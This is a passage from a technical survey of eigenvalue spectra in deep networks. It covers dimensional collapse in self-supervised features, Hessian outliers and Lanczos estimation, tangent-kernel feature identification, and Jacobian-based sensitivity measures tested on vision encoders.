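| 32 | 84.7% | 52.5% |
| 112 | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| 312 | 83.2% | 49.4% |

Removing 61% of the outputs instead of 6% lowered performance by only 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100. An encoder can adapt to a smaller space if the same outputs are missing throughout training, so the number of empty directions is a poor measure of how much useful information a network has lost.

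### A penalty on the backbone features

Demirel and colleagues apply a penalty directly to the backbone. The idea comes from the two-layer linear network, where the difference a² − b² stays constant during training. If the first layer starts out larger, with a² − b² = 0.25, then a can never fall below 0.5, so the first layer keeps that direction. Deep nonlinear networks don't conserve this difference exactly, so the researchers penalise the feature covariance instead. For a covariance matrix with eigenvalues λ and a mean vector μ, the penalty is

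$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\sum_i(\lambda_i-\ln\lambda_i-1)\right)$$

Each eigenvalue contributes nothing to the penalty at 1, about 1.8 at 0.01 and 4.1 at 0.0001. The implementation adds 0.0001 to each eigenvalue inside the logarithm, which keeps the penalty finite, so it discourages empty directions but doesn't forbid them. The implementation also averages several altered copies of each image before computing the covariance, so the penalty mainly encourages differences between images.

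The researchers added this penalty to six self-supervised methods, using a small vision transformer on ImageNet-100 and three random seeds. RankMe, the effective rank computed from singular values, rose substantially in the backbone for all six methods, and both nearest-neighbour and linear classifiers became more accurate. For DINO, however, the default penalty strength reduced accuracy, so the researchers chose one about 26 times smaller.

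They also tested whether any penalty against collapse would work equally well on the backbone. The method LeJEPA uses one called SIGReg, which pushes the projected vectors towards a normal distribution with equal variance in all directions. Applying SIGReg to LeJEPA's 512 backbone features as well had little effect on their rank:

| Measure | LeJEPA | With SIGReg on the backbone too |
|---|---|---|
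| RankMe, as a fraction of the features | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Average cosine between different images | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Linear classifier | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 52.4% | 48.1% |

A low average cosine does not prove a high rank. The average cosine fell almost to zero, but RankMe rose only from about 36 to 46 directions. Removing the mean vector shared by all images lowers the cosine but does not add variance in the empty directions.

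In a separate experiment without any penalty, Demirel and colleagues trained two-layer nonlinear networks with 50 hidden units, starting with larger weights in the first layer than in the second. The effective rank of the hidden features rose during training from 23 to between 29 and 32. The increase was smallest when the initial difference in weights was largest, so the linear theory describes nonlinear networks only roughly.

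### Telling the two patterns apart on a plot

Over-smoothing shows up in comparisons of tokens from the same image, plotted against depth. Dimensional collapse shows up in the eigenvalues of a centred covariance matrix computed from many images, plotted on a logarithmic scale. In their pure forms, they look like this:

| Plot | Tokens alike within each image | Directions missing across the dataset |
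|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between an image's tokens, by depth | Rises towards 1 | Can stay low |
| Share of total variance that lies within images, by depth | Falls towards 0 | Can stay the same |
| Eigenvalues of one image's uncentred token matrix | One dominates | Several can be large |
| Eigenvalues of the centred covariance across images | Can remain large in every direction | Drop sharply or form a long, weak tail |

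For example, if the tokens within each image were identical but the images differed in all 768 directions, the cosine plot would show complete collapse and the dataset-wide spectrum would show none. If all tokens varied freely within the same 50 directions, the cosines could average zero, but the dataset-wide spectrum would have only 50 nonzero eigenvalues.

Tokens can be similar for reasons other than attention. Patches of clear sky, for example, are already alike before the first block, so the cosine curve should start at the patch embeddings and use the same images throughout. High-norm tokens can also make one eigenvalue dominate an image's uncentred matrix, so the token norms should be reported alongside the cosine curve.

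A sharp drop in the dataset-wide spectrum can also come from neural collapse or from too few images. If adding images moves the drop, the small sample is at least part of the cause.

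## Spectra of the loss Hessian and related matrices

The spectrum of the loss Hessian, which measures the curvature of the training loss with respect to the weights, often resembles that of a feature covariance. Many eigenvalues are near zero, a few are large, and the number of large ones is often close to the number of classes.

### How the Hessian, the Gauss–Newton matrix and the tangent kernel are related

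Let J be the matrix of first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, with one row for each output on each example and one column for each weight. Let S hold the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Then, up to a factor for averaging over examples, the Hessian is

$$H = J^\top S J + R$$

The generalized Gauss–Newton matrix is JᵀSJ. The rest of the Hessian, R, contains the second derivatives of the outputs, each multiplied by the slope of the loss at that output, so it vanishes when the network fits every example perfectly. The empirical neural tangent kernel, JJᵀ, has a row and column for each output instead of each weight. Each entry measures how much a small training step that raises one output would change another.

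Prakash and colleagues use the fact that the Gauss–Newton matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as S^½JJᵀS^½. For squared error, S is the identity matrix, so the Gauss–Newton matrix and the tangent kernel share their nonzero eigenvalues. For cross-entropy, S depends on the predicted probabilities. With two classes, S scales with p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a predicted probability of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. The curvature of the loss can therefore fall as a classifier becomes more confident, even if its tangent kernel stays the same.

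A tiny network illustrates the differences. It multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Its one training example has input 1 and target 1, and its loss is ½(ab − 1)².

| Weights a, b | Output | Gauss–Newton eigenvalues | Hessian eigenvalues | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| 2, 0.5 | 1 | 4.25, 0 | 4.25, 0 | 4.25 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5, 0 | 0.75, −0.25 | 0.5 |

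The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) define the same function, but the leading eigenvalue at (2, 0.5) is more than twice that at (1, 1). Both have a zero eigenvalue, because raising one weight while lowering the other to match leaves the output unchanged. At (0.5, 0.5), the network doesn't yet fit its example, and R makes one Hessian eigenvalue negative. The Gauss–Newton matrix can't have negative eigenvalues when the loss is a convex function of the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are.

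### Lanczos iteration

For a network with 28 million weights, the Hessian has about 784 trillion entries, which would fill more than 3 petabytes. Lanczos iteration avoids storing this matrix because it only uses the matrix's products with vectors. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v, and automatic differentiation can compute it with about as much computation as a few gradients.

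1. Choose a random vector q₁ of length 1.
2. Compute Hq_k and record its inner product with q_k, called α_k.
3. Subtract from Hq_k its components along q_k and q_(k−1). Record the length of what remains, β_k, and divide by it to get the next vector, q_(k+1).
4. After m rounds, build an m × m matrix with the α's on its diagonal and the β's on either side, and compute its eigenvalues.

Repeated multiplication amplifies the directions with the most extreme eigenvalues, so about a hundred rounds usually give good estimates of the outliers. To estimate the whole distribution, the method weights each eigenvalue of the small matrix by the squared first entry of its eigenvector. Averaged over several random starts, these weights approximate the fraction of H's eigenvalues near each value. A single outlier among 28 million eigenvalues has an average weight of about 0.00000004, so it is visible only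 on a logarithmic scale.

Lanczos iteration handles equal eigenvalues badly. Suppose a matrix with a million rows has nine eigenvalues of 5 and the rest are 0. In exact arithmetic, the iteration stops after two rounds and returns 5 and 0 once each, with only one eigenvector from the nine-dimensional eigenspace for 5. In practice, rounding errors gradually make the iteration's vectors less perpendicular, and the software returns extra copies of eigenvalues it has already found, which look like near-ties. Making each new vector perpendicular to all earlier ones removes the copies, but requires storing those vectors. For 28 million weights, 100 vectors take up about 11 gigabytes. Starting from a block of several vectors reveals true ties.

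Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, points out a further problem with ReLU networks, which is that automatic differentiation treats the second derivative of ReLU as zero and so ignores its kink. For example, if the output is ReLU(x − w) and x follows a standard normal distribution, the computed second derivatives with respect to w average 0, but the second derivative of the average output is about 0.40 at w = 0. Measured Hessians of ReLU networks can therefore differ from the Hessian of the expected loss, however many images are used to compute them.

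### A bulk near zero and a few outliers

In 2016 and 2017, Sagun and colleagues first reported that most eigenvalues of the loss Hessian formed a bulk near zero, and that the number of outliers was often equal to the number of classes, C. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) states that their networks had only thousands of weights. One type had two hidden layers of 30 units and was trained to classify synthetic clusters of points, and another had a single hidden layer of 70 units and was trained on MNIST. In 2018, Papyan found the same pattern in full-size networks, including VGG11, a convolutional network with 28 million weights.

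Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how the gradient relates to the outliers. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Early in training, nearly all of the gradient's squared length came to lie in the space spanned by the ten leading Hessian eigenvectors. After about 100 steps this space changed little, while the space spanned by the next ten kept changing. The stability of the leading space was roughly constant for up to nine directions and declined from ten onwards, which suggests that C − 1 is the natural dimension of the space.

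Gur-Ari and colleagues covered more cases with a test that needs less computation, the cosine between the gradient g and Hg. They expected a cosine of about 0.87 if g were a random mixture of the leading eigenvectors, and close to zero if it were a random direction in the full weight space. The average cosines ranged from 0.86 for networks trained on random labels to 0.99 for a regression task.

The title of their paper goes further than these measurements. If the gradient has a component g along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, a step with learning rate η changes the loss along that eigenvector by approximately

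$$-\eta g^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\lambda g^2$$

When ηλ = 2, the two terms cancel, and the weights jump from one side of a valley to the other without descending. The gradient can therefore be large in steep directions while most of the lasting progress happens in flatter ones. Gur-Ari and colleagues state that their argument assumes the loss is approximately linear over one step, an assumption that fails here.

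Papyan later described a finer pattern: one very large eigenvalue, then C − 1 large ones, then C(C − 1) smaller ones that often merge into a "mini-bulk". For ten classes, these groups contain 1, 9 and 90 eigenvalues. To explain them, Papyan computes C gradients for every image, one for each label the image could have had. Under cross-entropy, the Gauss–Newton matrix is an average of the outer products of these vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities. Averaging the vectors over the images of each class leaves C² mean vectors, one for each pair of actual class and possible label. Different parts of their variation produce different groups of eigenvalues:

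| Part of the gradients | Eigenvalues it produces |
|---|---|
| Overall mean | The largest outlier |
| Differences between the class averages | C − 1 large outliers |
| Differences between possible labels within a class | C(C − 1) smaller outliers |
| Differences between images with the same class and possible label | The main bulk |

Subtracting one of these parts from the matrix removes the corresponding group from the spectrum. The largest outlier, like the dominant first eigenvalue of an uncentred feature covariance, arises because the mean has not been subtracted. The subtractions are convincing evidence of where the outliers come from, but they don't explain why training makes the differences between classes so large compared with those within them.

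### Deriving the outliers from class means

Garrod and Keating (2024), in *Unifying Low Dimensional Observations in Deep Learning*, derive the outliers from neural collapse. Their model treats the last layers of a classifier as linear. Suppose one of these layers has weights W and input features h, and the later layers multiply its output by a matrix A, so that the network's output is AWh. Now change W by a small multiple of uvᵀ, where u and v have length 1. Under squared error, the curvature of the loss in this direction is proportional to

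$$\lVert Au\rVert^2\times\text{average of }(v^\top h)^2$$

The first factor measures how strongly the later layers respond to u, and the second is the uncentred variance of the features along v. The layer's Hessian therefore combines an output sensitivity matrix with a feature covariance matrix, and each of its eigenvalues is the product of one eigenvalue from each matrix.

Under neural collapse in this model, the class means are perpendicular and equally long before centring, so the uncentred feature covariance has C equal nonzero eigenvalues. The other factor, AᵀA, does too. The eigenvalues of the layer's Hessian are products of the two factors' eigenvalues, so it has C² equal nonzero eigenvalues (100 for ten classes). Each corresponding eigenvector can be chosen as a matrix uvᵀ, where v is the mean of one class in this layer and u is the mean of the same or another class in the next layer.

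The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- Training can place the features that enter the linear layers anywhere, instead of computing them from images.
- The classes have equal numbers of images, and the layers have at least C units.
- The loss is squared error, with a moderate penalty on both the weights and the free features.
- Training has reached a global optimum.

Garrod and Keating also extend the analysis to ReLU layers and give conditions under which the full Hessian has the same pattern. Other researchers have shown that, with ReLU, collapse is not always the global optimum, although training often leads to it. Squared error makes all C² outliers equal, so the model doesn't reproduce Papyan's separation into larger and smaller groups. Garrod and Keating attribute this difference to the loss function and treat cross-entropy separately.

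They also show that a layer's gradient, without the weight penalty, is a sum of only C of the C² eigenvectors, those that pair a class with itself. They take this as matching the results of Gur-Ari and colleagues, but the match depends on the choice of eigenvectors. Since all C² eigenvalues are equal, the gradient is itself an eigenvector, and another equally valid set of eigenvectors would include it as one of its members.

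### Deriving the outliers from broken symmetry

Arjevani offers a different explanation that doesn't rely on neural collapse. In this account, the outliers come from eigenvalues that are exactly equal in a similar but more symmetric problem.

Suppose a rotation, reflection or permutation g leaves the Hessian unchanged, so that gᵀHg = H. If v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, then

$$H(gv)=g(Hv)=\lambda(gv)$$

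so gv is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Unless gv points along v, the eigenvalue must occur at least twice. For example, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1\\1&2&1\\1&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

is unchanged by any reordering of its three coordinates, and its eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1. Changing the diagonal to 2.1, 2 and 1.9 breaks the symmetry and splits the pair into about 1.06 and 0.94.

Arjevani's main results concern ReLU networks with three layers of weights, at a global optimum on data from C normally distributed clusters. In the symmetric version of the problem, only 2C − 1 eigenvalues stay clearly above zero, and one eigenvalue is repeated C − 1 times. In the original problem, this eigenvalue splits into C − 1 separate outliers. With 15 clusters, there are 29 eigenvalues clearly above zero in the symmetric version, and the repeated one splits into 14 outliers.

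For two clusters, removing the final layer's bias makes the nonzero eigenvalues occur in pairs, and restoring the bias splits the leading pair into the two observed outliers. Gur-Ari and colleagues had noticed a similar effect in a simple two-class model, where the two nonzero eigenvalues are equal until a change such as adding a bias separates them.

These symmetries usually aren't visible in the weights, since swapping or rescaling hidden units generally changes the trained weights even when the Hessian has repeated eigenvalues. Arjevani instead combines a symmetry of the data with a symmetry of the network's derivatives. For example, if the data distribution is the same after swapping two input coordinates, and the network's derivatives are the same after a matching swap of changes to the first-layer weights, then that swap of weight changes also leaves the Hessian the same.

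This account covers cases that class-based explanations miss. In a regression task with a single output, the number of outliers grew in proportion to the number of inputs, although there were no classes. Unlike the usual rank argument, the account also explains large numbers of zero eigenvalues without assuming that the weights outnumber the training examples. With 50,000 images and ten outputs, the Gauss–Newton matrix of a 28-million-weight network has rank at most 500,000, but with enough images this bound no longer implies any zero eigenvalues. Under cross-entropy, adding the same amount to every class score doesn't change the loss, so a final layer with 2,048 input features always contributes at least 2,048 zero eigenvalues.

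The evidence for large image models is still limited. The detailed analysis covers three-layer networks and synthetic data. Spectra from MNIST fit the theory once Arjevani allows for the geometry of the weight space, and the applications to convolutional networks and transformers are only sketched. The theory also needs a suitable symmetric problem close to the real one. Without a rule for choosing that problem in advance, it is hard to say which spectra would count against it.

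### Hessian spectral collapse in continual learning

A network that learns many tasks in succession can lose plasticity, meaning it no longer learns new tasks unless researchers reset its weights. Prakash and colleagues measured the Hessian just before training on each new task. They define Hessian spectral collapse as the loss of most of the Hessian's meaningful curvature directions. They count the remaining directions with the ε-rank, the number of eigenvalues above a threshold ε.

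The threshold comes from a simplified network whose Jacobian J stays constant during training. Under squared error, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error vector by I − ηG, where G = JJᵀ and η is the learning rate. After k steps, the error along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ is (1 − ηλ)ᵏ times its original size. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, training removes almost all of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, but leaves 90% of it if the eigenvalue is 0.01. Shrinking the error a thousandfold requires an eigenvalue of at least 0.69. The network therefore cannot learn a new task in the available time if much of the task's error lies along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

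The networks learned four kinds of task sequence. In one, Continual ImageNet, a convolutional network learned to distinguish one random pair of ImageNet classes after another. With ordinary training, the Hessian had a broad range of positive eigenvalues at the start of task 50, but only a few isolated nonzero ones at the start of task 300. Tasks that started with a higher ε-rank tended to end with higher test accuracy.

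A few outliers above a bulk near zero is also the normal pattern for a classifier that has finished training. It indicates a problem here because the network still has a large error to correct. Overconfidence may contribute to the pattern, since the matrix S in the Gauss–Newton formula shrinks for confident predictions whether they are right or wrong. This would fit the results on Permuted MNIST, where each task rearranges the pixels differently. In the infinite-width limit, rearranging pixels leaves the tangent kernel unchanged, but in the experiments the kernel weighted by S collapsed and its ε-rank tracked accuracy.

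The proposed remedy, L2-ER, combines a penalty on large weights (L2) with a reward for a high effective rank of the features (ER). It is justified by approximating a layer's Gauss–Newton matrix as the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, the uncentred covariance of the layer's input features and the covariance of the loss gradients at its outputs. The rank of a Kronecker product is the product of the two ranks, so features with rank 50 and gradients with rank 9 would give 450 directions with nonzero curvature. Under this approximation, raising the rank of the features therefore raises the rank of the Gauss–Newton matrix.

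| Method | Task sequences on which plasticity declined |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | All four |
| Effective-rank reward only | All four |
| Weight penalty only | Continual ImageNet |
| Weight penalty and layer normalisation | Permuted MNIST |
| Resetting little-used units (continual backpropagation) | Incremental CIFAR, which adds five classes at a time |
| Limiting the singular values of weight matrices | Incremental CIFAR |
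| L2-ER | None |

On the fourth sequence, in which a simulated robot walks on ground with changing friction, only ordinary training and the effective-rank reward failed. That reward failed on every sequence when used alone, so low feature rank can't be the whole cause of lost plasticity.

A weight penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights adds 2λ to every Hessian eigenvalue, whatever the network has learned, and pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards a solution of the new task. Including the penalty in the Hessian can therefore make the network look healthier than it is, so it is better to measure the spectrum without it. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence that spectral collapse causes loss of plasticity is empirical. Other methods that preserve plasticity, such as continual backpropagation, also kept the spectrum broad. This supports their claim, but it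 would also be expected if collapse and loss of plasticity had a common cause.

### Negative eigenvalues and eigenvalue repulsion

Vision transformers don't always follow the pattern of a bulk near zero with positive outliers. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, found many negative Hessian eigenvalues in a vision transformer and few in a ResNet. Training on more data reduced the number of negative eigenvalues. These must come from the remainder R, so the Gauss–Newton matrix alone can't explain them. Vision transformers are still accurate classifiers, because accuracy depends on the outputs at the current weights, and negative curvature means only that the loss curves downwards in some direction from there.

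The spacing between eigenvalues raises a different difficulty. Exact symmetry produces ties, but neighbouring eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix avoid one another. The gap between the eigenvalues of a 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries a and b and off-diagonal entry c is

$$\sqrt{(a-b)^2+4c^2}$$

It is zero only if a equals b and c is zero, and a random matrix rarely comes close to meeting both conditions at once. For large random matrices, if s is the gap divided by the average gap, its density is approximately

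$$\frac{\pi s}{2}\,e^{-\pi s^2/4}$$

Under this formula, fewer than 1% of gaps between eigenvalues are smaller than a tenth of the average gap, compared with almost 10% if the eigenvalues fell independently. *Appearance of Random Matrix Theory in Deep Learning* (Baskerville, Granziol and Keating, 2022) reports that the Hessians of several networks closely matched the random-matrix prediction.

This is consistent with the theories of the outliers. Nearly all the gaps in a Hessian spectrum lie in the bulk, so spacing statistics are weak evidence about the few large eigenvalues, and broken symmetry would also remove exact ties. Repulsion doesn't make the bulk's eigenvectors stable either. If 28 million eigenvalues lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the average gap is about seven billionths, and an error far smaller than any realistic sampling error would mix neighbouring eigenvectors.

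### Whether the eigenvectors can be read as features

A Hessian eigenvector is a list of changes to the weights, so it isn't a direction in feature space. For a single layer, an analyst can rearrange the list into a matrix with the same shape as the layer's weights. If this matrix is close to uvᵀ, then v is a direction among the layer's input features and is open to interpretation. In Garrod and Keating's model, v can be a class mean, but because all C² eigenvalues are equal, software may return a blend such as

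$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(u_1v_1^\top+u_2v_2^\top\right)$$

If the u's and v's are perpendicular, this matrix has two equal singular values, so it doesn't single out any feature direction. Gur-Ari and colleagues found similar instability in real networks, where individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly during training inside a leading subspace that barely moved.

Eigenvectors of the tangent kernel are easier to inspect because they have one entry for each output on each example, so they pick out groups of images. In a fully collapsed classifier, however, inspecting them would only recover the labels. All images of a class have identical features, so in Garrod and Keating's model the leading eigenspace of a layer's kernel consists of patterns that are constant within each class.

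Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested the approach on two small networks with known features. One was a toy model that stores many features in few dimensions, and the other was a network with one hidden layer that learned modular addition. In both, the kernel's spectrum dropped sharply after a group of leading eigenvalues, and the corresponding eigenspaces lined up with the known features, which for modular addition are waves of particular frequencies (Fourier features). Computing the kernel separately for each layer also helped to locate features in particular layers. Some eigenvectors also looked interpretable in a language model with 270 million parameters, but none of the tests involved an image model.

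The approach assumes that the tangent kernel at the end of training approximately describes the function the network has learned. *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* calls this the empirical NTK hypothesis, and notes that researchers have confirmed it in some cases but don't know in general when it holds.

Lin gave the programme lower priority in *Progress Report* (November 2026). The work had turned to whether two observations from modular addition would apply more widely: a gap opened in the spectrum once the network had learned its features, and the eigenvectors rotated to align with those features. Lin studied both with mean-field theory, which replaces the interactions among many units with their average effect.

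Modular addition may be an unusually favourable case. Adding 1 to an input shifts the answer by 1, wrapping around at the modulus. If the kernel shares this symmetry, sine and cosine waves can always be chosen as its eigenvectors, and the two waves at each frequency have equal eigenvalues. The agreement with Fourier features could then be due in large part to the symmetry of the task. Photographs have no comparable exact symmetry, so an image classifier would be a more demanding test. The test would need a network that has not fully collapsed and eigenvectors that identify something other than the class labels.

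## Spectra of the Jacobian: which feature directions affect the output

The Jacobian of the output with respect to the features measures how strongly the rest of the network responds to variation along each feature direction, information the feature covariance doesn't contain.

### Variance and influence

In the earlier two-feature example, the output is the first feature minus the second. The first principal component, (1, 1), holds 90% of the variance, but removing it leaves every output unchanged. The output depends only on the second component, (1, −1), so every image gets the same output if that component is removed.

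Sensitivity alone can also mislead. A third direction with a sensitivity of 100 would dominate JᵀJ, but it would add nothing to the differences between outputs if the features did not vary along it across images. For a linear decoder, the total output variance is the trace of CJᵀJ, here 9 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, so a direction contributes only if the features vary along it and the decoder is sensitive to it.

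Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, compared sensitivity with variance across feature directions in the small DINOv2 model. They averaged JᵀJ over images and patch positions, where J is the Jacobian with respect to a single patch token after the first block. The 64 most influential of the 384 directions accounted for 78.7% of the sensitivity but only 33.7% of the variance. Their overlap with the first 64 principal components (the average squared cosine of the principal angles) was 0.358, compared with 0.167 expected for random directions.

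After the last block, the overlap was 0.060, well below the random level. Only the final LayerNorm follows that block, so this may be because its learned factors shrink the most variable features.

The influential directions also matched human perception better. Saini and colleagues used distances between features to predict how badly people thought a distortion had damaged a picture. The average rank correlation with human scores was 0.772 using all 384 directions, 0.851 using 64 principal components and 0.905 using the 64 most influential directions. PCA worked better with fewer components, so the comparison at 64 overstates the advantage of the influential directions. When each method used its best number of directions, the correlation on the tuning data was 0.883 for PCA and 0.913 for the influential directions.

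### The pullback metric and κ(r)

A decoder is any later part of a network that turns a layer's features into an output, such as a depth map. If the layer has N tokens of D features and the output has M numbers, J has M rows and ND columns. A small change v in the features changes the output by about Jv, whose squared length is

$$\lVert Jv\rVert^2=v^\top J^\top J\,v$$

The pullback metric JᵀJ therefore gives the decoder's sensitivity in every feature direction. (The Gauss–Newton matrix has a similar form, with derivatives taken with respect to the weights.) Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of J, and the fraction of sensitivity held by the top r directions is

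$$\kappa(r)=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_r^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

If the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, then κ(1) = 9/11, or about 82%. No other set of r perpendicular directions can account for a larger fraction of the sum of squared singular values than the top r singular directions.

Near-ties between eigenvalues affect κ(r) much less than they affect eigenvectors. If two eigenvalues of JᵀJ are 10 and 9.8, noise can easily swap their eigenvectors, but keeping the second instead of the first loses only 2% of the captured sensitivity. Saini and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind that doesn't require a spectral gap. When they re-estimated their matrix from new image crops, it changed by 8.4%, but the new top 64 directions lost at most 0.35% of the sensitivity that the original ones captured.

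JᵀJ describes how small changes around one image affect the output. A ReLU unit with a strongly negative input has a derivative of zero, although a large enough change would switch it on. A direction with zero sensitivity can therefore still affect the output when an analyst removes it or moves far along it.

### Estimating κ(r) without forming J

For 257 tokens of 768 features and a depth map of 50,000 values, J has about 10 billion entries and JᵀJ about 39 billion. Automatic differentiation can compute Jv and Jᵀu for given vectors without storing either matrix. Bond and colleagues use these products as follows:

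1. Draw a random vector z whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and compute ‖Jz‖². The terms that mix different entries of z average to zero, so the mean over many draws is the total sensitivity. They use 100 draws.
2. Start with r random vectors, multiply each by J and then by Jᵀ, and make the results perpendicular. Each round multiplies the component along a singular vector by σ², so the strongest directions soon dominate.
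3. Add up ‖Jv‖² over the resulting r vectors and divide by the total from step 1.

With r = 20 and two rounds, this takes about 140 pairs of products per image.

Two rounds are too few for some spectra. Averaged over the 20 directions, the squared sine of the angle between the estimated and true subspaces was 0.011 for one depth decoder but 0.254 for DINOv2's CLS vector. These errors can only make κ(20) too low, apart from noise in the total. The bias is probably small, because in a flat spectrum the output is nearly as sensitive to the wrong directions as to the right ones.

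Saini and colleagues use a simpler method for a single token. They compute the gradient of a random combination of the outputs with respect to every patch token in one backward pass. Averaging the outer products of these gradients gives a 384 × 384 estimate of JᵀJ. Computing it from 100 images took 35 seconds on one GPU. The estimate leaves out interactions between patches, so its spectrum isn't comparable with one that covers all tokens at once.

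### Sensitivity in depth, camera and CLS outputs

Bond and colleagues measured κ(20) on 50 ImageNet images. Depth Anything V2 estimates the distance to each point in an image, while VGGT reconstructs a scene in 3D, including the camera's position. The last column shows how unevenly the 20 directions are spread over the tokens, where 0 is perfectly even.

| Output | Layer of the features | κ(20) | Unevenness over tokens |
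|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2, depth | 2 | 95.6% | 0.026 |
| Depth Anything V2, depth | 10 | 96.6% | 0.026 |
| DINOv2, final CLS vector | 10 | 33.4% | 4.06 |
| VGGT, depth | 16 | 76.2% | 0.63 |
| VGGT, point cloud | 8 | 96.6% | 0.59 |
| VGGT, camera | 16 | about 100% | not reported |

The camera result follows from the size of the output. VGGT describes a camera with nine numbers, so J has nine rows and JᵀJ has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues. The top 20 directions therefore include all of them, whatever the network has learned. Bond and colleagues also report that κ(20) stayed at 0.99 with a measure of camera change better suited to rotations, but the same limit on rank guarantees that result. A smaller r, such as 3, would make the test informative.

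The size of the output also matters when judging the other values. For DINOv2, κ(20) fell steadily with depth, from 58% at layer 2 to 33% at layer 10. If the 768 numbers of the CLS vector responded equally to 768 perpendicular feature directions, κ(20) would be 20/768, or 2.6%. The spectrum at layer 10 is therefore far from flat, even though 20 directions account for only a third of the sensitivity.

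Bond and colleagues consider VGGT's depth and point cloud too complex for a low-rank approximation, citing effective ranks of 282 and 212. They measured these ranks at the input to VGGT's decoders, not at the layers in the table, so the point cloud's effective rank of 212 and its 96.6% describe different spectra and need not conflict.

### Many directions but few tokens

An output's sensitivity can be concentrated in a few feature directions without being concentrated in a few tokens, and vice versa. An output that averages one feature over all 257 tokens is sensitive to only one feature direction, but equally sensitive to every token. If the output instead copies all 768 features of one token, its sensitivity is spread over 768 directions but lies entirely in that token.

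Bond and colleagues measure how unevenly each top singular vector is spread across tokens. They split the vector into one block per token and divide the standard deviation of the blocks' lengths by their mean. If k of the 257 tokens contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the result is √(257/k − 1). DINOv2's value of 4.06 therefore corresponds to about 15 equally important tokens.

They tested whether the sensitive tokens matter by merging the others. A small network predicted each token's share of the top 20 directions, and they merged the lowest-ranked tokens into similar ones. Merging 5% of the tokens changed the final CLS vector by a cosine distance of 0.00001, compared with 0.0017 for randomly chosen tokens. With half the tokens merged, the distances were 0.021 for the lowest-ranked tokens and 0.034 for random ones. This is good evidence that the local derivatives identify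 dispensable tokens.

The even spread for Depth Anything V2 is less certain. Reducing the depth map to between 8 × 8 and 32 × 32 values raised unevenness at layer 10 from 0.026 to between 0.98 and 1.44, while κ(20) stayed between 96% and 98%. Output resolution can therefore change which tokens seem to matter.

### The Jacobian of the whole encoder

We can also compute the Jacobian of the encoder's final vector with respect to the pixels. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, this Jacobian has 150,528 columns, and its right singular vectors are patterns of pixel changes rather than feature directions. It shows how many kinds of small change in a picture alter the final vector, without a separate decoder.

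The whole-encoder Jacobian and the layer-to-output Jacobian can give different results for the same layer. By the chain rule, the whole-encoder Jacobian is the layer-to-output Jacobian multiplied by the pixel-to-layer Jacobian. If no small pixel change moves the features along some direction, that direction contributes nothing to the product, however strongly the output would respond to it.

Chung and Kim used the whole-encoder Jacobian in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* to test whether an evenly spread feature spectrum helps a network represent how the parts of a scene fit together. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they estimated singular values from 32 random directions, refined by power iteration, and computed

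$$\text{Jacobian effective rank}=\frac{(\sum\sigma)^2}{\sum\sigma^2}$$

This is the participation ratio formula applied to singular values, and it can't exceed 32 here. As with RankMe, using σ instead of σ² gives weak directions more weight.

### Twenty-six encoders and a binding task

The task tests binding, the ability to represent which property belongs to which part of a scene. A query picture shows two different shapes side by side, such as a red circle to the left of a green square. The correct match has the same shapes in the same positions but in new colours. Two of the three wrong pictures swap the shapes, and the third repeats the left shape on the right. The encoder's choice is the picture whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the query's. Guessing among the four pictures gives 25% accuracy.

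Across the 26 encoders, accuracy correlated more strongly with Jacobian effective rank (0.69) than with the participation ratio of the feature covariance (0.10). The table shows eight of the encoders.

| Encoder | Participation ratio / features | Jacobian effective rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins, ResNet-50 | 0.11 | 28.8 | 44.6% |
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 0.06 | 28.8 | 43.6% |
| SwAV, ResNet-50 | 0.08 | 29.9 | 34.0% |
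| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | 0.22 | 24.2 | 30.2% |
| MAE, ViT-B/16 | 0.00 | 27.9 | 18.2% |
| Supervised ViT-L/16 | 0.11 | 14.9 | 18.2% |
| Supervised ConvNeXt-Base | 0.00 | 18.7 | 14.6% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 0.13 | 18.7 | 13.0% |

The correlation held after Chung and Kim controlled for the number of features (0.69) or parameters (0.54). On images of random noise it was 0.62, but the correlation between rankings was only 0.38 (p = 0.054). Untrained versions of the networks had an average Jacobian effective rank of about 31 on noise, and training lowered the value in every model, so a high value does not by itself indicate successful training.

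### What the binding scores measure

Twenty-one of the 26 encoders scored below 25%, many by far more than chance would explain over 500 trials. An encoder that encoded only which shapes were present would give the correct picture and the two swapped ones equal similarity and score about 33%. Lower scores mean that something else, perhaps colour, systematically raised the similarity of the wrong pictures. The task therefore measures what dominates cosine similarity, which can differ from what the vector contains.

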